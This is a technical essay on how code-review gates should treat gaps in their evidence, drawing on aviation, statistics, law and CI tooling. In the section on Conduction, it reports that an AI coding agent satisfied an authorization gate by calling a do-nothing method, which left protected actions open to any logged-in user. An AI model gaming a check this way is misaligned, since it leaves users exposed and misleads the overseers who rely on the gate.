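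The BEA recommended that EASA require a review of how the stall warning works in flight when measured speeds are very low. It also asked EASA and the US regulator, the FAA, to consider requiring an angle-of-attack display that pilots can read directly. The computers had detected that the speed measurements had failed, but the pilots saw only messages about the consequences, such as the loss of the autopilot. The BEA asked EASA to study a dedicated warning that would tell the crew when the speed measurements fail.

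Using the angle readings at all times would also be risky. AIN's *EASA Issues AD for A320/330/340 Flight Manuals* (2014) reports that when angle-of-attack probes are blocked, the automatic protection may continuously command the nose down, and in the worst case the pilots cannot stop it even by pulling the sidestick fully back. A gate for code can block a change while its evidence is in doubt, but an aircraft in flight has no equivalent safe state. A doubtful reading may still be good enough to trigger a warning for the pilots to assess, even if it is not good enough to move the controls.

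We can't know whether a continuous warning would have saved flight 447. The crew had not responded to 54 seconds of continuous warning, and the BEA thinks recovery was doubtless already impossible when the captain returned. Its list of causes includes the pilots' control inputs and gaps in their training. Air France and a French pilots' union put more weight on the warning, which they told FlightGlobal had been misleading. In May 2026 a Paris appeals court convicted Airbus and Air France of corporate manslaughter, reversing their 2023 acquittal, and both companies said they would appeal, according to DW's *French court finds Airbus, Air France guilty in 2009 crash* (2026).

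### Rubin's condition for ignoring missing data

Statisticians face a general version of the same problem when they decide whether they can ignore why some data are missing. *Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) gives the standard answer. Its main condition is that the data are "missing at random", which means that, given the data the analyst has, the chance of the gaps falling where they did does not depend on the missing values. The name is misleading, because the gaps may still follow a pattern.

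*Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, an introduction to Rubin's categories, gives the example of a scale that ran out of batteries. The gaps are unrelated to anyone's weight, so the data are "missing completely at random". If a clinic weighs fewer of its older patients but records everyone's age, and age fully accounts for the gaps, the weights are "missing at random". But if the scale shows an error for anyone above 150 kilograms, the gaps depend on the missing weights themselves, so the data are "missing not at random" and the average of the recorded weights is too low.

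In symbols, let O stand for the observed values, U for the unobserved ones and M for the pattern of gaps. For the O and M that the analyst actually has, the condition is that

P(M | O, U) = P(M | O) for every possible U.

To see why this makes the gaps ignorable, let θ be a hypothesis about the world, such as a particular average weight. The probability of everything the analyst sees is a sum over the values that the missing data might have:

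P(O, M | θ) = Σ_U P(O, U | θ) × P(M | O, U)

If Rubin's condition holds, the last factor is the same in every term, so it can move outside the sum:

P(O, M | θ) = P(M | O) × P(O | θ)

The factor for the gaps no longer involves θ, so it cannot favour one hypothesis over another. The derivation also assumes that whatever governs the gaps is "distinct" from θ, which Rubin lists as a separate condition for this kind of inference. Methods based on sampling distributions also require that the observed data are "observed at random".

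The condition fails when the hazard removes the data. On flight 447 the angle readings disappeared because the angle was so large. A payment program would have the same problem if it crashed on very large refunds before logging them.

The stall warning did not meet Rubin's condition, and it also treated a missing angle reading as if it were a safe one. From about 2:12 onwards, no valid reading was below 35 degrees. An analyst who wrongly assumed that the readings were missing at random would have filled the gaps from the valid readings around them and kept the warning on.

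Owners cannot tell from the evidence alone whether its gaps are harmless. Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues show in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* that for every fitted model in which the gaps depend on the missing values, another model without that dependence fits the observed data equally well. The two models can make different predictions about the missing values.

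A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose a team has records of 100 past changes. Of the 80 readable records, 8 show a fault, and the other 20 records are missing. Here are two explanations:

| | Faults do not affect the records | Some faults destroy the record |
|---|---|---|
| Readable records showing a fault | 8 | 8 |
| Readable records showing no fault | 72 | 72 |
| Missing records that hid a fault | 2 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
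| Overall fault rate | 10% | 28% |

Both explanations fit the readable records perfectly, so the team cannot tell which is right by studying those records further. It would have to recover some of the missing records or learn how they were lost.

Analysts can also easily call gaps in data "random" without checking what the word implies. Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found that writers have used "missing at random" inconsistently, causing confusion about when an analyst may ignore the gaps. They add that inference from incomplete data should generally account for the pattern of gaps as well as the observed values.

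### How a shared cause can make a worse test look better

Suppose a gate checks 1,000 changes and abstains on the 300 that have gaps in their evidence. The gap hides a defect in 15 of those changes and is harmless in the other 285. The owners then add a relevance test that correctly clears 80% of the harmless gaps, so 228 sound changes go through.

The number of defects that go through with them depends on how often the test wrongly clears a harmful gap. Suppose the rate is 10% if the test uses independent evidence, but rises to 80% if the fault behind the gap also affects the test:

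| | Independent test | Test with a shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless gaps cleared, of 285 | 228 | 228 |
| Harmful gaps cleared, of 15 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Abstentions remaining | 70.5 | 60 |
| Defect rate among cleared changes | 0.65% | 5% |

The fractions are averages over many such batches. The test with the shared cause lets through eight times as many defects, yet it leaves fewer abstentions, 60 instead of about 71. The difference consists entirely of defective changes that should have stayed blocked, so owners who choose the relevance test with the fewest remaining abstentions would choose the worse one.

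The 5% defect rate matches the rate among the 300 changes before any test, because the test with the shared cause clears harmful and harmless gaps equally often. The owners would do just as well by clearing 80% of the gaps at random.

A shared cause does damage even if it affects only some of the gaps. If it makes the test clear every harmful gap in one-fifth of cases, and the error rate is 10% in the rest, the overall rate is

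0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 10% = 28%.

On average, 4.2 defects then go through, almost three times as many as with the independent test. The number of abstentions falls only from 70.5 to 67.8, which few owners would notice. To detect the problem, owners have to look for defects among the changes the test cleared, for example through a random audit.

### Good's theorem

Even poor evidence usually contains some information, so it may seem too strong to say that a gate "cannot" use untrusted evidence in this way. In a well-known 1967 result, the statistician I. J. Good proved that, within Leonard Savage's standard decision theory, a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) recounts that Frank Ramsey had anticipated the result in an unpublished note, and that Janina Hosiasson had published an early version of the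 argument in 1931.

The proof compares acting now with looking first. Let a be an action, s a possible state of the world and U(a, s) the value of taking that action in that state. An agent who acts now can expect

max_a Σ_s P(s) U(a, s).

If the agent first learns a result e, the best action may differ from one result to another. Before looking, the agent can therefore expect

Σ_e P(e) max_a Σ_s P(s | e) U(a, s).

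The second amount is never smaller than the first. After looking, the agent could still take the action that seemed best beforehand, which would give the first amount on average. Switching to a better action after some results can only raise that average.

The 300 changes with gaps illustrate the theorem. Suppose passing a sound change earns 1 point, passing a defective one loses 100, and blocking a change scores 0. Passing all 300 would give 285 − 1,500 = −1,215 points, so without a relevance test the owners should block them all. With the independent test, they can pass the changes it clears and expect 228 − 150 = 78 points.

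If the test has the shared cause, passing the changes it clears would give 228 − 1,200 = −972 points. Owners who know about the shared cause will ignore the test, keep blocking and get 0. The test therefore leaves their score unchanged, which is consistent with Good's theorem.

The owners are harmed when they have the bad test but believe it is the good one. They then expect to gain 78 points but instead lose 972. The theorem does not protect against this, because it measures the benefit of evidence by the agent's own probabilities, including how likely the agent thinks each test result is in each state. Good results in practice are therefore guaranteed only if the agent knows how reliable the evidence is.

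Owners who are unsure about the test's reliability can include their doubt in the calculation. Let q be the probability that the test has the shared cause. The expected share of harmful gaps it clears is then 0.1 + 0.7q, and passing the cleared changes is worthwhile only if

228 > 100 × 15 × (0.1 + 0.7q),

which means that q must be below about 7.4%. The owners need to be about 93% sure that there is no shared cause. If a defect cost more than 152 points, even the independent test would not be good enough to justify passing a change.

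Untrusted evidence may count as much as its known reliability justifies, but the owners have to learn that reliability from another source.

In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and traces the problem to the proof's assumptions. One assumption that matters for gates is that looking at the evidence does not affect the outcome. That may stop being true once people know which evidence a gate uses. If a "documentation only" label is enough to clear a gap, developers in a hurry have a reason to add it to other changes, and the label becomes less reliable.

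### The unverified download in retire.js

Even a careful owner cannot discount weak evidence if nothing shows that it is weak. The security tool retire.js had this problem. It scans software for JavaScript components with known flaws, using a downloaded database of security advisories. Normally it checks a certificate to confirm that the database comes from the genuine server. The `--insecure` option turns that check off, so someone on the network could supply a false database. If that database omitted the relevant advisories, a scan of vulnerable software would find nothing wrong.

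The option to run without the certificate check was deliberate, but the scan reports did not record its use. Runs with and without the check could produce identical reports in both of the formats that other programs commonly read. A gate that received a clean report therefore could not determine whether the scanner had verified its source.

The maintainer rejected a first complaint because the option worked as intended. A second version described the two runs with identical output, and the maintainer accepted it. Version 5.5.0 fixed part of the problem and version 5.6.0 fixed the rest. The option still turns off the check, but the reports now record that somebody used it. The maintainer left the on-screen output alone, reasoning that the person reading the screen chose the option.

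The new entry records which option the operator chose. Someone who tampers with the download can change the list of advisories, but that alone does not change the operator's choice. A gate can therefore safely abstain whenever the entry shows that the check was off. It should be more careful when a report has no such entry, because reports from older versions never had one.

### The bootstrapping rule in US evidence law

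Courts have had to decide how far a doubtful statement may support itself when nobody can quantify its reliability. US courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered as proof of what it asserts. In an exception of sorts, a prosecutor may use one conspirator's statement against another if the speaker made it during the conspiracy and to further it. But sometimes the statement itself is the main evidence that the defendant belonged to the conspiracy.

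In *Glasser v. United States* (1942), the Supreme Court held that a co-conspirator's statement could be used against a defendant only if other evidence connected the defendant to the conspiracy. Otherwise, it wrote, hearsay would "lift itself by its own bootstraps" and become proper evidence. Many lower courts took this to mean that a judge had to ignore the statement altogether when deciding whether to admit it.

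The Court relaxed that rule in *Bourjaily v. United States* (1987). An informant had arranged to sell cocaine to Angelo Lonardo, who said on a recorded call that he had a friend with questions about the drug. They agreed on a sale in a hotel car park, where the friend would be waiting. The FBI arrested William Bourjaily there after Lonardo put the cocaine in his car. The Court held that the judge could consider Lonardo's statements together with these events when deciding whether Bourjaily had joined the conspiracy. It reasoned that pieces of evidence may together prove something that none of them proves alone.

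Bourjaily's arrival was evidence beyond the statements, so the Court did not have to decide whether the statements alone would have been enough. A 1997 amendment to Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence settled that question. The judge must consider the statement, but it cannot by itself establish that the conspiracy existed or that the defendant took part. The amendment applies the same principle to statements by people who supposedly worked for the defendant or had authority to speak for the defendant.

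The word "alone" has the same role here as in the asymmetry rule. Suppose a developer claims in a note that an unresolved call in the payment program only produces reports. By analogy with the amended rule, the gate could take the note into account if the settings file also pointed to a reporting function, but the note alone would not be enough.

The support has to be independent, or the gate will count the same evidence twice. Among the 300 changes with gaps, the odds that a gap is harmless are 285 to 15, or 19 to 1. The independent relevance test is eight times as likely to clear a harmless gap as a harmful one, so a clearance raises the odds to 152 to 1. A second clearance, from a test of the same quality, would raise them to 1,216 to 1 if the two tests make their errors independently. If the second test reads the same file and always gives the same result as the first, its clearance leaves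 the odds at 152 to 1.

A gate's owners have reason to be stricter than the courts. After a judge admits a statement, the defence can still attack it and the jury can disbelieve it, but once a gate accepts a note and clears the last gap, the change goes ahead. The amended rule also sets no minimum for the other evidence, so a statement could supply most of the proof with only slight support. Owners who adopt a similar rule have to decide how strong the independent evidence must be before the untrusted evidence counts at all.

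## Reviewing only what a change touches

Software teams often limit a gate to counting only the gaps in what a change touches. This is called diff-scoped review, after the diff, the list of lines or files that a change adds, removes or edits. It would suit the refund gate's owners, since a spelling correction in a help page touches nothing near a payment. But "what a change touches" can mean only the changed lines, the whole of every changed file, or everything that a dependency map shows the change could affect. A dependency map records which parts of a program rely on which others, and a call graph is one kind.

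The change that moves the permission check from `refund()` to `admin_refund()` has no unresolved calls in its changed lines, so a gate that examines only those lines has no reason to abstain. If both functions are in one file and the analysis resolved every call there, examining the whole file makes no difference, because the dangerous call is in another file.

To find the affected code, the gate starts at the edited functions and follows the call graph back to their callers. From `refund()` it reaches `admin_refund()`, and then whatever calls `admin_refund()`. The graph has no arrow from the dangerous call to `refund()`, so the gate passes the change without ever reaching the file that contains that call.

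| What the gate examines | With the call graph as it is | If the graph had the missing arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Changed lines | Pass | Pass |
| Changed files | Pass | Pass |
| Code the graph shows as affected | Pass | Fail |

A gate that examines only changed lines or files is wrong here because a change to one file can make unchanged code in another file dangerous. Its reasoning is not circular, though, because the diff is independent evidence of which text changed. Version control computes the diff by comparing two saved copies of the code, and whatever left the calls unresolved cannot affect that comparison. Following dependencies addresses the problem of unchanged code, but the gate then relies on the same call graph that made it abstain, so its reasoning becomes circular.

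For the spelling correction, a better option than any of these is to build the program with and without the correction and compare the results. If the two builds are identical byte for byte, and the program doesn't read the help page while running, the correction cannot have changed where any call leads. The 30 unresolved calls remain unresolved, but the owners know this change did not make them more dangerous.

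The diff can also give the gate a reason to look further. It shows that `check_permission()` was removed from `refund()`, and a careful reviewer will ask what else calls `refund()`. The owners could add a rule to the gate that if a change removes a permission check from a function, someone must account for every caller of that function before the change merges.

### Warnings during code review

There is a strong practical case for diff-scoping. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019) describes how Facebook introduced Infer, a tool that looks for bugs without running the code. At first, Infer checked the whole codebase of Facebook's Android app every night. The Infer team assigned 20 to 30 of the issues it reported to the developers who seemed best placed to fix them. Almost nobody acted on these issues, although the team believed that fewer than a fifth were false alarms.

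The team then had Infer comment on each change during code review. Developers fixed over 70% of the issues it reported, though the analysis and its rate of false alarms had not changed. Facebook's earlier post announcing Infer's public release had put the figure at around 80%.

Facebook's developers explained that a report about old code makes them put aside their current problem and recall an older one, whereas during review they already have the code in mind. They also said it can be hard to find the right person to fix an old bug, because whoever wrote the code may have left.

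This was not a controlled experiment. The nightly list was short, and its issues were in code already merged, so developers may have thought them less urgent than problems in a change they were about to merge. Even so, the difference is very large, and it matters because warnings help only when developers act on them.

The figures support showing developers warnings about their own changes, but Infer's analysis covers more than the changed code. Infer summarises what each procedure requires and what it may return, then uses that summary wherever another procedure calls it. This lets it follow a fault through several files without analysing the whole codebase again. In OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, it traced one bug to a value that came from several calls away. When the team looked at bug fixes in 2017, over half of those for some categories, including data races and security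 issues, involved more than one procedure, so a tool that examined each procedure separately would have missed those bugs.

A broad analysis can be fast. Zoncolan, Facebook's tool for finding security and privacy bugs, could process over 100 million lines of code in less than 30 minutes. It ran on every change, so it could process a trillion lines a day.

Infer also gives a gate little reason to pass a change when it finds no bugs. It comments on a change, and people decide whether to merge it. Its designers accept some missed bugs to keep false alarms down. For data races, where two parts of a program use the same memory at once and at least one of them writes to it, they gave up on proving that code was free of races and instead proved that, under certain assumptions, an idealised version of the tool reports only real ones. This lets developers trust its warnings, but it does not rule out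 missed races.

### AI reviewers and context

A small scope may also help when the reviewer is a language model. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026) contains 350 pull requests with human reviewers' comments. Kumar tested eight models on 100 of the pull requests, scoring them mainly on how many of the human reviewers' points they found and deducting for invented problems and repetition.

Each model reviewed every pull request with three amounts of context. The smallest contained the diff and a short summary. The next added surrounding code, and the largest also included outlines of the tests. These are the scores for four of the models, on a scale from 0 to 1:

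| Model | Diff only | With surrounding code | With test outlines too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.190 | 0.135 | 0.122 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.181 | 0.132 | 0.118 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.170 | 0.125 | 0.135 |
| GPT-4o | 0.134 | 0.110 | 0.090 |

All eight models scored lower with the most context than with the diff alone, although two Mistral models recovered slightly at the last step. The models performed poorly throughout. With only the diff, they found 21% to 31% of the points that people had raised.

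Some of the largest drops came where surrounding code should have helped most. When a problem depended on unchanged code in the same file, Sonnet's score fell from 0.22 to 0.10 once it received that code. Kumar thinks the models had trouble focusing on the changed lines, and recommends giving them only the diff. Length alone probably doesn't explain the drops, because the largest context was only about 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) longer than the smallest.

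The benchmark cannot show how often a diff-only review misses a fault elsewhere in the program. Its answer key is the comments people made during ordinary reviews, and in about two-thirds of the 350 pull requests the problem was visible in the changed lines. If the human reviewers overlooked a dangerous caller in an untouched file, a model's score did not suffer for overlooking it too. The largest context was also far smaller than a typical repository, and stronger models have appeared since. A team could follow Kumar's advice and still use a separate tool to search the repository for callers.

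What a reviewer can see also affects what it abstains over. Xie, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MATHLIBPR*, asked AI systems whether proposed changes to Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, were ready to merge. Every change had already passed its build checks, and the systems could answer "uncertain". Some models received only a prompt containing the diff and related material, while coding agents could also read a copy of the repository. The table shows how often their uncertain answers raised particular concerns:

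| Concern | DeepSeek, prompt only | Qwen, prompt only | Codex, with repository | Claude Code, with repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation | 76% | 83% | 76% | 86% |
| Naming | 4% | 4% | 59% | 43% |
| Imports | 1% | 1% | 32% | 9% |
| Overlap | 3% | 1% | 29% | 6% |

Xie and colleagues conclude that the systems' abstentions partly reflect what each could see. The evidence is only suggestive, because the systems differ in more than their access and Codex was uncertain about just 41 or so of 1,000 changes. Goedel, a prompt-only model already trained on Mathlib, also mentioned imports and overlap in about 17% of its uncertain answers. Still, the pattern is what one would expect. A reviewer that receives only the diff is unlikely to abstain because of a caller in another file, so its owners cannot assume the callers are safe just because it didn't abstain.

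Access to the repository did not make the agents good judges. When given the most information, Codex approved 92% of the changes that were ready but rejected only 12% of those that were not.

### Choosing which tests to run

The same question arises when a test suite takes too long to run on every change. Regression test selection means running only the tests that a change can affect. In 1997, Gregg Rothermel and Mary Jean Harrold described what makes such a selection "safe": it includes every existing test that can reveal a fault in the changed program. If T is the full set of tests and S is the selection, S is safe when

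for every test t in T, if t reveals a fault in the changed program, then t is in S.

A safe selection therefore reveals every fault that the full suite would. The guarantee depends on conditions, such as that only the code has changed since the earlier test runs. It also covers only existing tests, so if no test uses the hidden route to `refund()`, even a safe selection will let the refund change through.

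Suppose a test triggers the dangerous call as a user without permission and checks that the program refuses. The test passed before the change and would fail after it. A static selector works out from the code which functions each test can reach. It finds no route from this test to `refund()`, so it leaves the test out, and the gate reports that all affected tests have passed.

This mistake comes from reflection, which lets a program choose calls at run time. A selector that ignores reflection can be unsafe even if it handles every ordinary call correctly.

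A dynamic selector uses a record of which functions each test ran last time. If a test took the hidden route, the record includes `refund()`, and the selector will choose that test when someone edits the function. The record doesn't depend on the call graph, because it comes from observing calls rather than predicting them. But if someone edits the settings file so that another test now reaches `refund()`, the record will be out of date. To catch this, the selector would also have to track the settings file and rerun the tests that read it.

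Owners can measure how often a selector misses failing tests by running the full suite on a random sample of changes and counting the failures among the tests it left out. This measurement does not rely on the dependency map, but it cannot detect faults that no test checks for.

### GitHub's path filters

GitHub offers a simpler kind of selection. A team can add a path filter to a workflow, which is a set of automated jobs, so that it runs only when a change includes certain files. The filter needs a list of changed files, but GitHub cannot always get a complete one. If GitHub fails to produce the diff in time, or somebody pushes more than 1,000 commits at once, the workflow always runs. But GitHub also limits a diff to 300 files. If none of the first 300 matches the filter, the workflow does not run, even if a later file would have matched.

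The first rule is cautious because it runs the check when evidence is missing. The second treats a shortened list as complete. A post in Japanese, *GitHub Actionsで大量差分時にワークフローが起動しない問題と解決策*, shows the effect. Its author set up five workflows, each watching a different directory, then added 100 empty files to every directory. All five workflows should have started, but only three did, as one would expect if GitHub considered only 300 of the 500 files.

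Few people edit 300 files by hand, but an automated tool can easily change that many, for instance by reformatting a whole project. Human reviewers are also less likely to read such a large change closely.

If a team requires a workflow that the filter skips, the pending check blocks the merge. This is safe, but it also blocks every change that edits only documentation. Mergify's *Path filters are not a CI gate* describes a workaround that it attributes to GitHub's documentation. The team adds a second workflow with the same job name, which runs on the other files and only reports success. GitHub now advises against requiring workflows that can be skipped.

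With the workaround in place, the path filter decides whether the change passes. Suppose a change edits 300 documentation files and one payment file, and the payment file comes last in the list. The real tests do not start, because the filter checks only the first 300 files. The substitute workflow starts instead and reports success. Without the workaround, the change would have stayed blocked.

A team that writes its own filter can treat any list of 300 files as possibly incomplete and run every check. The Japanese post suggests a third-party tool that detects changes in one central workflow and starts the others as needed. But its example also puts a path filter on the central workflow, so 300 files from elsewhere in the project could still prevent it from starting.

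Even a complete list shows only which files changed. Suppose the refund gate runs only when program code changes, and somebody edits the settings file so that one of the 29 harmless calls now leads to `refund()`. No code has changed, so the filter skips a gate that would have abstained.

A diff can also omit work that other people have merged. For a pull request, GitHub compares the latest version of the branch with the point where the branch last synced with the shared code. Suppose a colleague has since merged a new function that calls `refund()` and relies on the permission check inside it. Neither the refund change's diff nor a call graph built from its branch includes that function. Each change is safe alone, but together they send money without a permission check. To catch this, the gate has to examine the code that would result from the merge. Teams can achieve the same thing by having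 GitHub require a branch to be up to date before it merges.

### Conduction's gates

Conduction, which builds apps for the collaboration platform Nextcloud, has had some gates that examined too much and others that examined too little. Its *Retrospective* (2026) describes a system in which AI agents write and review code and eight automatic gates check it. In April 2026, two changes were stuck for days, partly because the gates scanned the whole repository and kept failing both changes over two old faults in a file neither had touched. The reviewing agents could not fix those faults because the file lay outside the changes under review.

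Conduction limited the gates to the files in the diff. In a trial on another pull request, the full scan found two failures in an unchanged file, while the narrower scan passed all eight gates on the 19 changed files. Limiting the gates was a reasonable decision about who should fix old faults, but someone still had to deal with the faults left in the repository.

Some gates needed an exception or a different rule. One looks for orphaned authorization methods, meaning permission checks that nothing calls. It now examines only methods defined in changed files, but it still searches the whole repository for their callers. Otherwise it would wrongly report a method as orphaned when all its callers were in unchanged files. However, if a change deletes the last call to a permission check defined in an unchanged file, the gate will not examine that check.

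Another gate checks an app's outside packages for known security flaws. It now runs only when a change edits the files that list those packages. But someone can discover a flaw in a package at any time, so an app can become vulnerable without any change to its own files. A scheduled scan would catch flaws discovered between edits.

With the narrower scope, both changes passed code review, but a security review stopped one of them. Another of the eight gates required certain methods to call an authorization check, but it searched only for a call with the right sort of name. The agent writing the code had satisfied it by calling a method that did nothing, so any logged-in user could have performed the protected actions. The security reviewer, also an AI agent, read that method and found that it ignored the user's identity.

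Conduction's *CI/CD and Code Standards* describes checks that covered too little. In thirteen apps, the command for checking style rules used a file pattern that matched only one level of directories, so the check could pass without opening any file in a deeper directory. A formatting tool that crashed while loading its settings could report that no files needed correction. At one point, 22 repositories were using an old version of the gate package, while 16 gates across the company's apps had stopped working but still reported a pass.

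People notice an overly wide scope because it blocks their work. They have much less reason to notice a check that passes without opening the files, as with Jeon's release gate. A file count would help here too, because version control can list every style file in an app regardless of the pattern the checker uses. The gate can compare that list with the files the checker opened and abstain if the checker skipped any.

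Reporting a gap correctly is not enough if nobody closes it. One of Conduction's gates was supposed to compare two copies of a shared interface, but it ran in a job that never installed the package containing one of them, so it could only report that it had verified nothing. Conduction concluded that a gate has not been shown to work if it has always skipped its check.

Conduction also ran into a missing connection like the one in the refund example, but it caused false alarms instead of hiding a danger. One app looked up a shared service by a name written as plain text. The gate that required authorization checks could not connect the text to the service, which was enforcing the permissions, so it raised 50 false alarms. The results differed because this gate searches for protection, while the refund gate searches for dangerous routes, and each gate misses what it cannot trace. Conduction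 now requires most code that uses the service to declare it openly, so that people and tools can trace the connection.

### Using a call graph to set priorities

An incomplete call graph can still help people decide what to examine first. *Trailmark turns code into graphs*, from the security company Trail of Bits, introduces a tool that builds call graphs from source code in 17 languages, which the AI model Claude can query. The company uses it to sort mutation testing results. In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to a program, such as replacing `<` with `<=`, and checks whether the tests detect them. A changed version that no test detects, called a surviving mutant, may reveal a gap in the tests, or it may be harmless because the change doesn't affect the program's behaviour.

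In a Go implementation of Ed448, a digital signature scheme, 45 of 583 mutants survived. Claude used the call graph to classify 33 of them as harmless and 12 as real gaps. Nine of the survivors changed limits on the digits that an algorithm produces. That algorithm can never produce digits that would reveal the change, and the call graph indicated that the affected functions ran only in contexts where this was true.

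The argument about the digits comes from the algorithm and does not depend on the graph, but the claim that no other code calls those functions does depend on it. Relying on the graph is probably a small risk in arithmetic code, which seldom chooses functions by name at run time. In the payment program, the same step would dismiss the dangerous call.

Other uses of the graph can still work when it misses calls. In libhydrogen, a compact encryption library, the graph showed 37 direct calls to one function that every cryptographic operation depends on. If the graph missed some calls, that function is at least as important as it seemed. Trailmark can also compare graphs from before and after a change. For the refund change, the comparison should show that `refund()` no longer calls `check_permission()`, which would be a good reason to have a person review the change.

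## Rules that ask only for no new gaps

Owners can also narrow an abstention by comparing the program with its own past. They record the gaps in an earlier state of the program, the baseline, and let a change through if it adds no gaps to that record. Under this no-new-gaps rule the spelling correction passes despite the 30 unresolved calls, because all 30 were there before. The rule has three versions:

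- The count version passes a change if the number of gaps does not rise.
- The list version passes a change if every gap in the new program is already in the baseline.
- The behaviour version passes a change if the gate can still verify every behaviour it could verify before.

If G is the set of gaps and V is the set of behaviours that the gate can verify, the three conditions are

|G_new| ≤ |G_old|, G_new ⊆ G_old and V_old ⊆ V_new.

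The refund change moves the permission check from `refund()` to `admin_refund()`. It leaves the same 30 unresolved calls in the program, so both the count version and the list version pass it, even though it makes an existing gap dangerous.

The behaviour version can stop the change because the gate can no longer verify that `refund()` never sends money without checking permission. In the old program, reading `refund()` is enough to verify this, whatever calls it. In the new program it depends on every caller, and any of the 30 unresolved calls might be a call to `refund()`.

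This works only if the gate reads the code of `refund()`. The refund gate's actual rule concerns routes to `refund()`, and under that rule it was already abstaining on the old program, so an owner could argue that the change creates no new gap. If the gate ignores unresolved calls, it counts the behaviour as verified before and after the change, so the change also passes.

| Version of the rule | Old program | New program | Verdict |
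|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 30 gaps | 30 gaps | Pass |
| List | 30 calls | The same 30 calls | Pass |
| Behaviour, judged by routes on the call graph | Unverifiable | Unverifiable | Pass |
| Behaviour, ignoring unresolved calls | Verified | Verified | Pass |
| Behaviour, judged by the code of `refund()` and all its possible callers | Verified | Unverifiable | Block |

### Why teams adopt these rules

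Most teams that adopt such a rule already have more warnings than they can handle. *A Study of Static Warning Cascading Tools (Experience Paper)* (Guo, Kallingal Joshy and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 1,600 warnings for each of two versions of `find`, a standard file-search program. Many such warnings mark gaps, because a tool for proving code safe warns wherever the proof fails.

Logozzo, Lahiri and colleagues write in *Verification Modulo Versions* (2014) that working through the whole list can easily take several weeks on a medium-sized project. They add that developers have reason to trust old code more than new code, since people have already tested, reviewed and used the old code. Developers may even leave a known bug alone because fixing it would break compatibility.

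Commercial tools build this preference into their gates. Sonar's *Understanding quality gates* describes the default gate in SonarQube Cloud, a service that checks code. The gate requires new code to have no new bugs or vulnerabilities, and tests must cover at least 80% of it. Sonar says it aims to keep standards high for new code rather than put a lot of effort into repairing old code. For a pull request, the service applies only conditions on new code, even if the team has also set conditions for the whole program. By default, it also ignores the test condition when a change has fewer than 20 new lines, so the refund change, which adds only one, would be exempt.

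A gate that looks only at totals has its own weakness, which the documentation for covgate illustrates with test coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests. A program has 10,000 lines and 85% coverage, and its gate requires 80%. A developer adds 200 untested lines. Coverage becomes

8,500 / 10,200 = 83.3%,

so the change passes. Two more changes like it would also pass, and only the fourth would take coverage below 80%. The well-tested old code makes up for the untested new code. covgate calculates coverage for the changed lines alone, so it would find 0% and fail the first change.

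The documentation also claims that requiring 80% coverage of each change guarantees that overall coverage never falls. That is wrong for the program in its own example. If tests cover 160 of the 200 new lines, the change meets the requirement, but overall coverage drops from 85% to 84.9%. And if a developer deleted a test of old payment code, that code would lose coverage without any of its lines changing, so a calculation limited to changed lines would miss the loss.

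### New gaps that pass as old ones

The count version allows a developer to swap one gap for another. ESLint, which checks JavaScript code against a set of rules, has a baseline of this kind. ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* (2025) explains that a team turning on a new rule can record the existing violations in a file and enforce the rule only for later ones. The file stores the number of violations of each rule in each source file. If a source file has two recorded violations of a rule and a developer repairs one and adds another, the number is still two and the check passes.

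When a file has more violations of a rule than the number recorded, ESLint reports all of them, because the record does not show which are new. When the file has fewer, ESLint warns that the record is out of date and suggests a command to update it. Until somebody runs that command, each repair leaves room for a new violation. FindBugs, a checker for Java, had a looser baseline. Logozzo and colleagues report that one warning in the baseline would usually hide every later warning of the same type in the same method, so even the count could rise.

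The list version prevents swaps if the gate can tell which gaps are the same in both versions of the code. That is difficult because code moves. For example, a baseline might identify warnings by line number and contain a warning at line 40. A developer then inserts a new faulty statement at line 40, which pushes the old faulty statement to line 41. The tool hides the new warning, because line 40 is in the baseline, and reports the old warning as new. Logozzo and colleagues use an example like this to show that matching by text or position can produce the opposite of what the team wants.

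Better matching methods also compare the surrounding code, but they still make mistakes. Li and Yang (2022), in *Tracking the Evolution of Static Code Warnings*, tested the best earlier method on four large Java projects. In one case, three similar statements moved from lines 201, 203 and 205 to lines 205, 207 and 209. The method looked for exact matches first, so it paired the old line 205 with the new line 205, although these were different statements. It then classified two old warnings as removed and two unchanged ones as new.

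Li and Yang checked 1,445 warnings that the method had classified as new and found that only 999 (69.1%) were new. Renamed code and shifted lines caused many of the errors. Their own method raised the share of correct labels across new and removed warnings from 64.4% to 90.3%.

These figures measure how often the method labels an old warning as new, which is the less dangerous mistake for a gate. Li and Yang sampled only warnings that the method had labelled new or removed, so the sample cannot show how many new warnings the method had labelled as old. They considered this a small problem because most matches are exact and exact matches are rarely wrong, but the mistake at line 205 was an exact match.

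Guo and colleagues found a related problem in real code, where a developer had added a line identical to one nearby. A tool that compares text can match the old line to the new copy. They also found the opposite problem, where text comparison could no longer match the lines that called a function after a developer renamed it from `fprintf` to `checked_fprintf`.

Perfect matching would not help with a gap that the tool cannot detect in either version. covgate's documentation criticizes two common coverage report formats for recording results by line and discarding detail about the paths within a line. For example, a line might refund an order if the customer cancelled it or the shop lost it. A test of a cancelled order runs the line, so a report by line marks it as covered even if no test has tried a lost order. If a change then breaks the handling of lost orders, the report shows no gap before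 or after the change.

### Baselines that nobody checked

An accurate baseline can also contain faults, because recording a gap does not mean that anyone has examined it. One ESLint command, for example, records every existing violation at once, including any from a dangerous change merged the day before. Later runs will not report those violations unless the count rises.

SonarQube Cloud does not compute a gate verdict until a project's second analysis, so the first can set a starting point that no gate has checked. Problems can also enter the old code later. According to Sonar's *Quality standards and new code*, a team can define new code as whatever changed in a recent period, 30 days by default. If nobody acts on a problem within that time, it becomes part of the overall code, and conditions on new code no longer apply to it.

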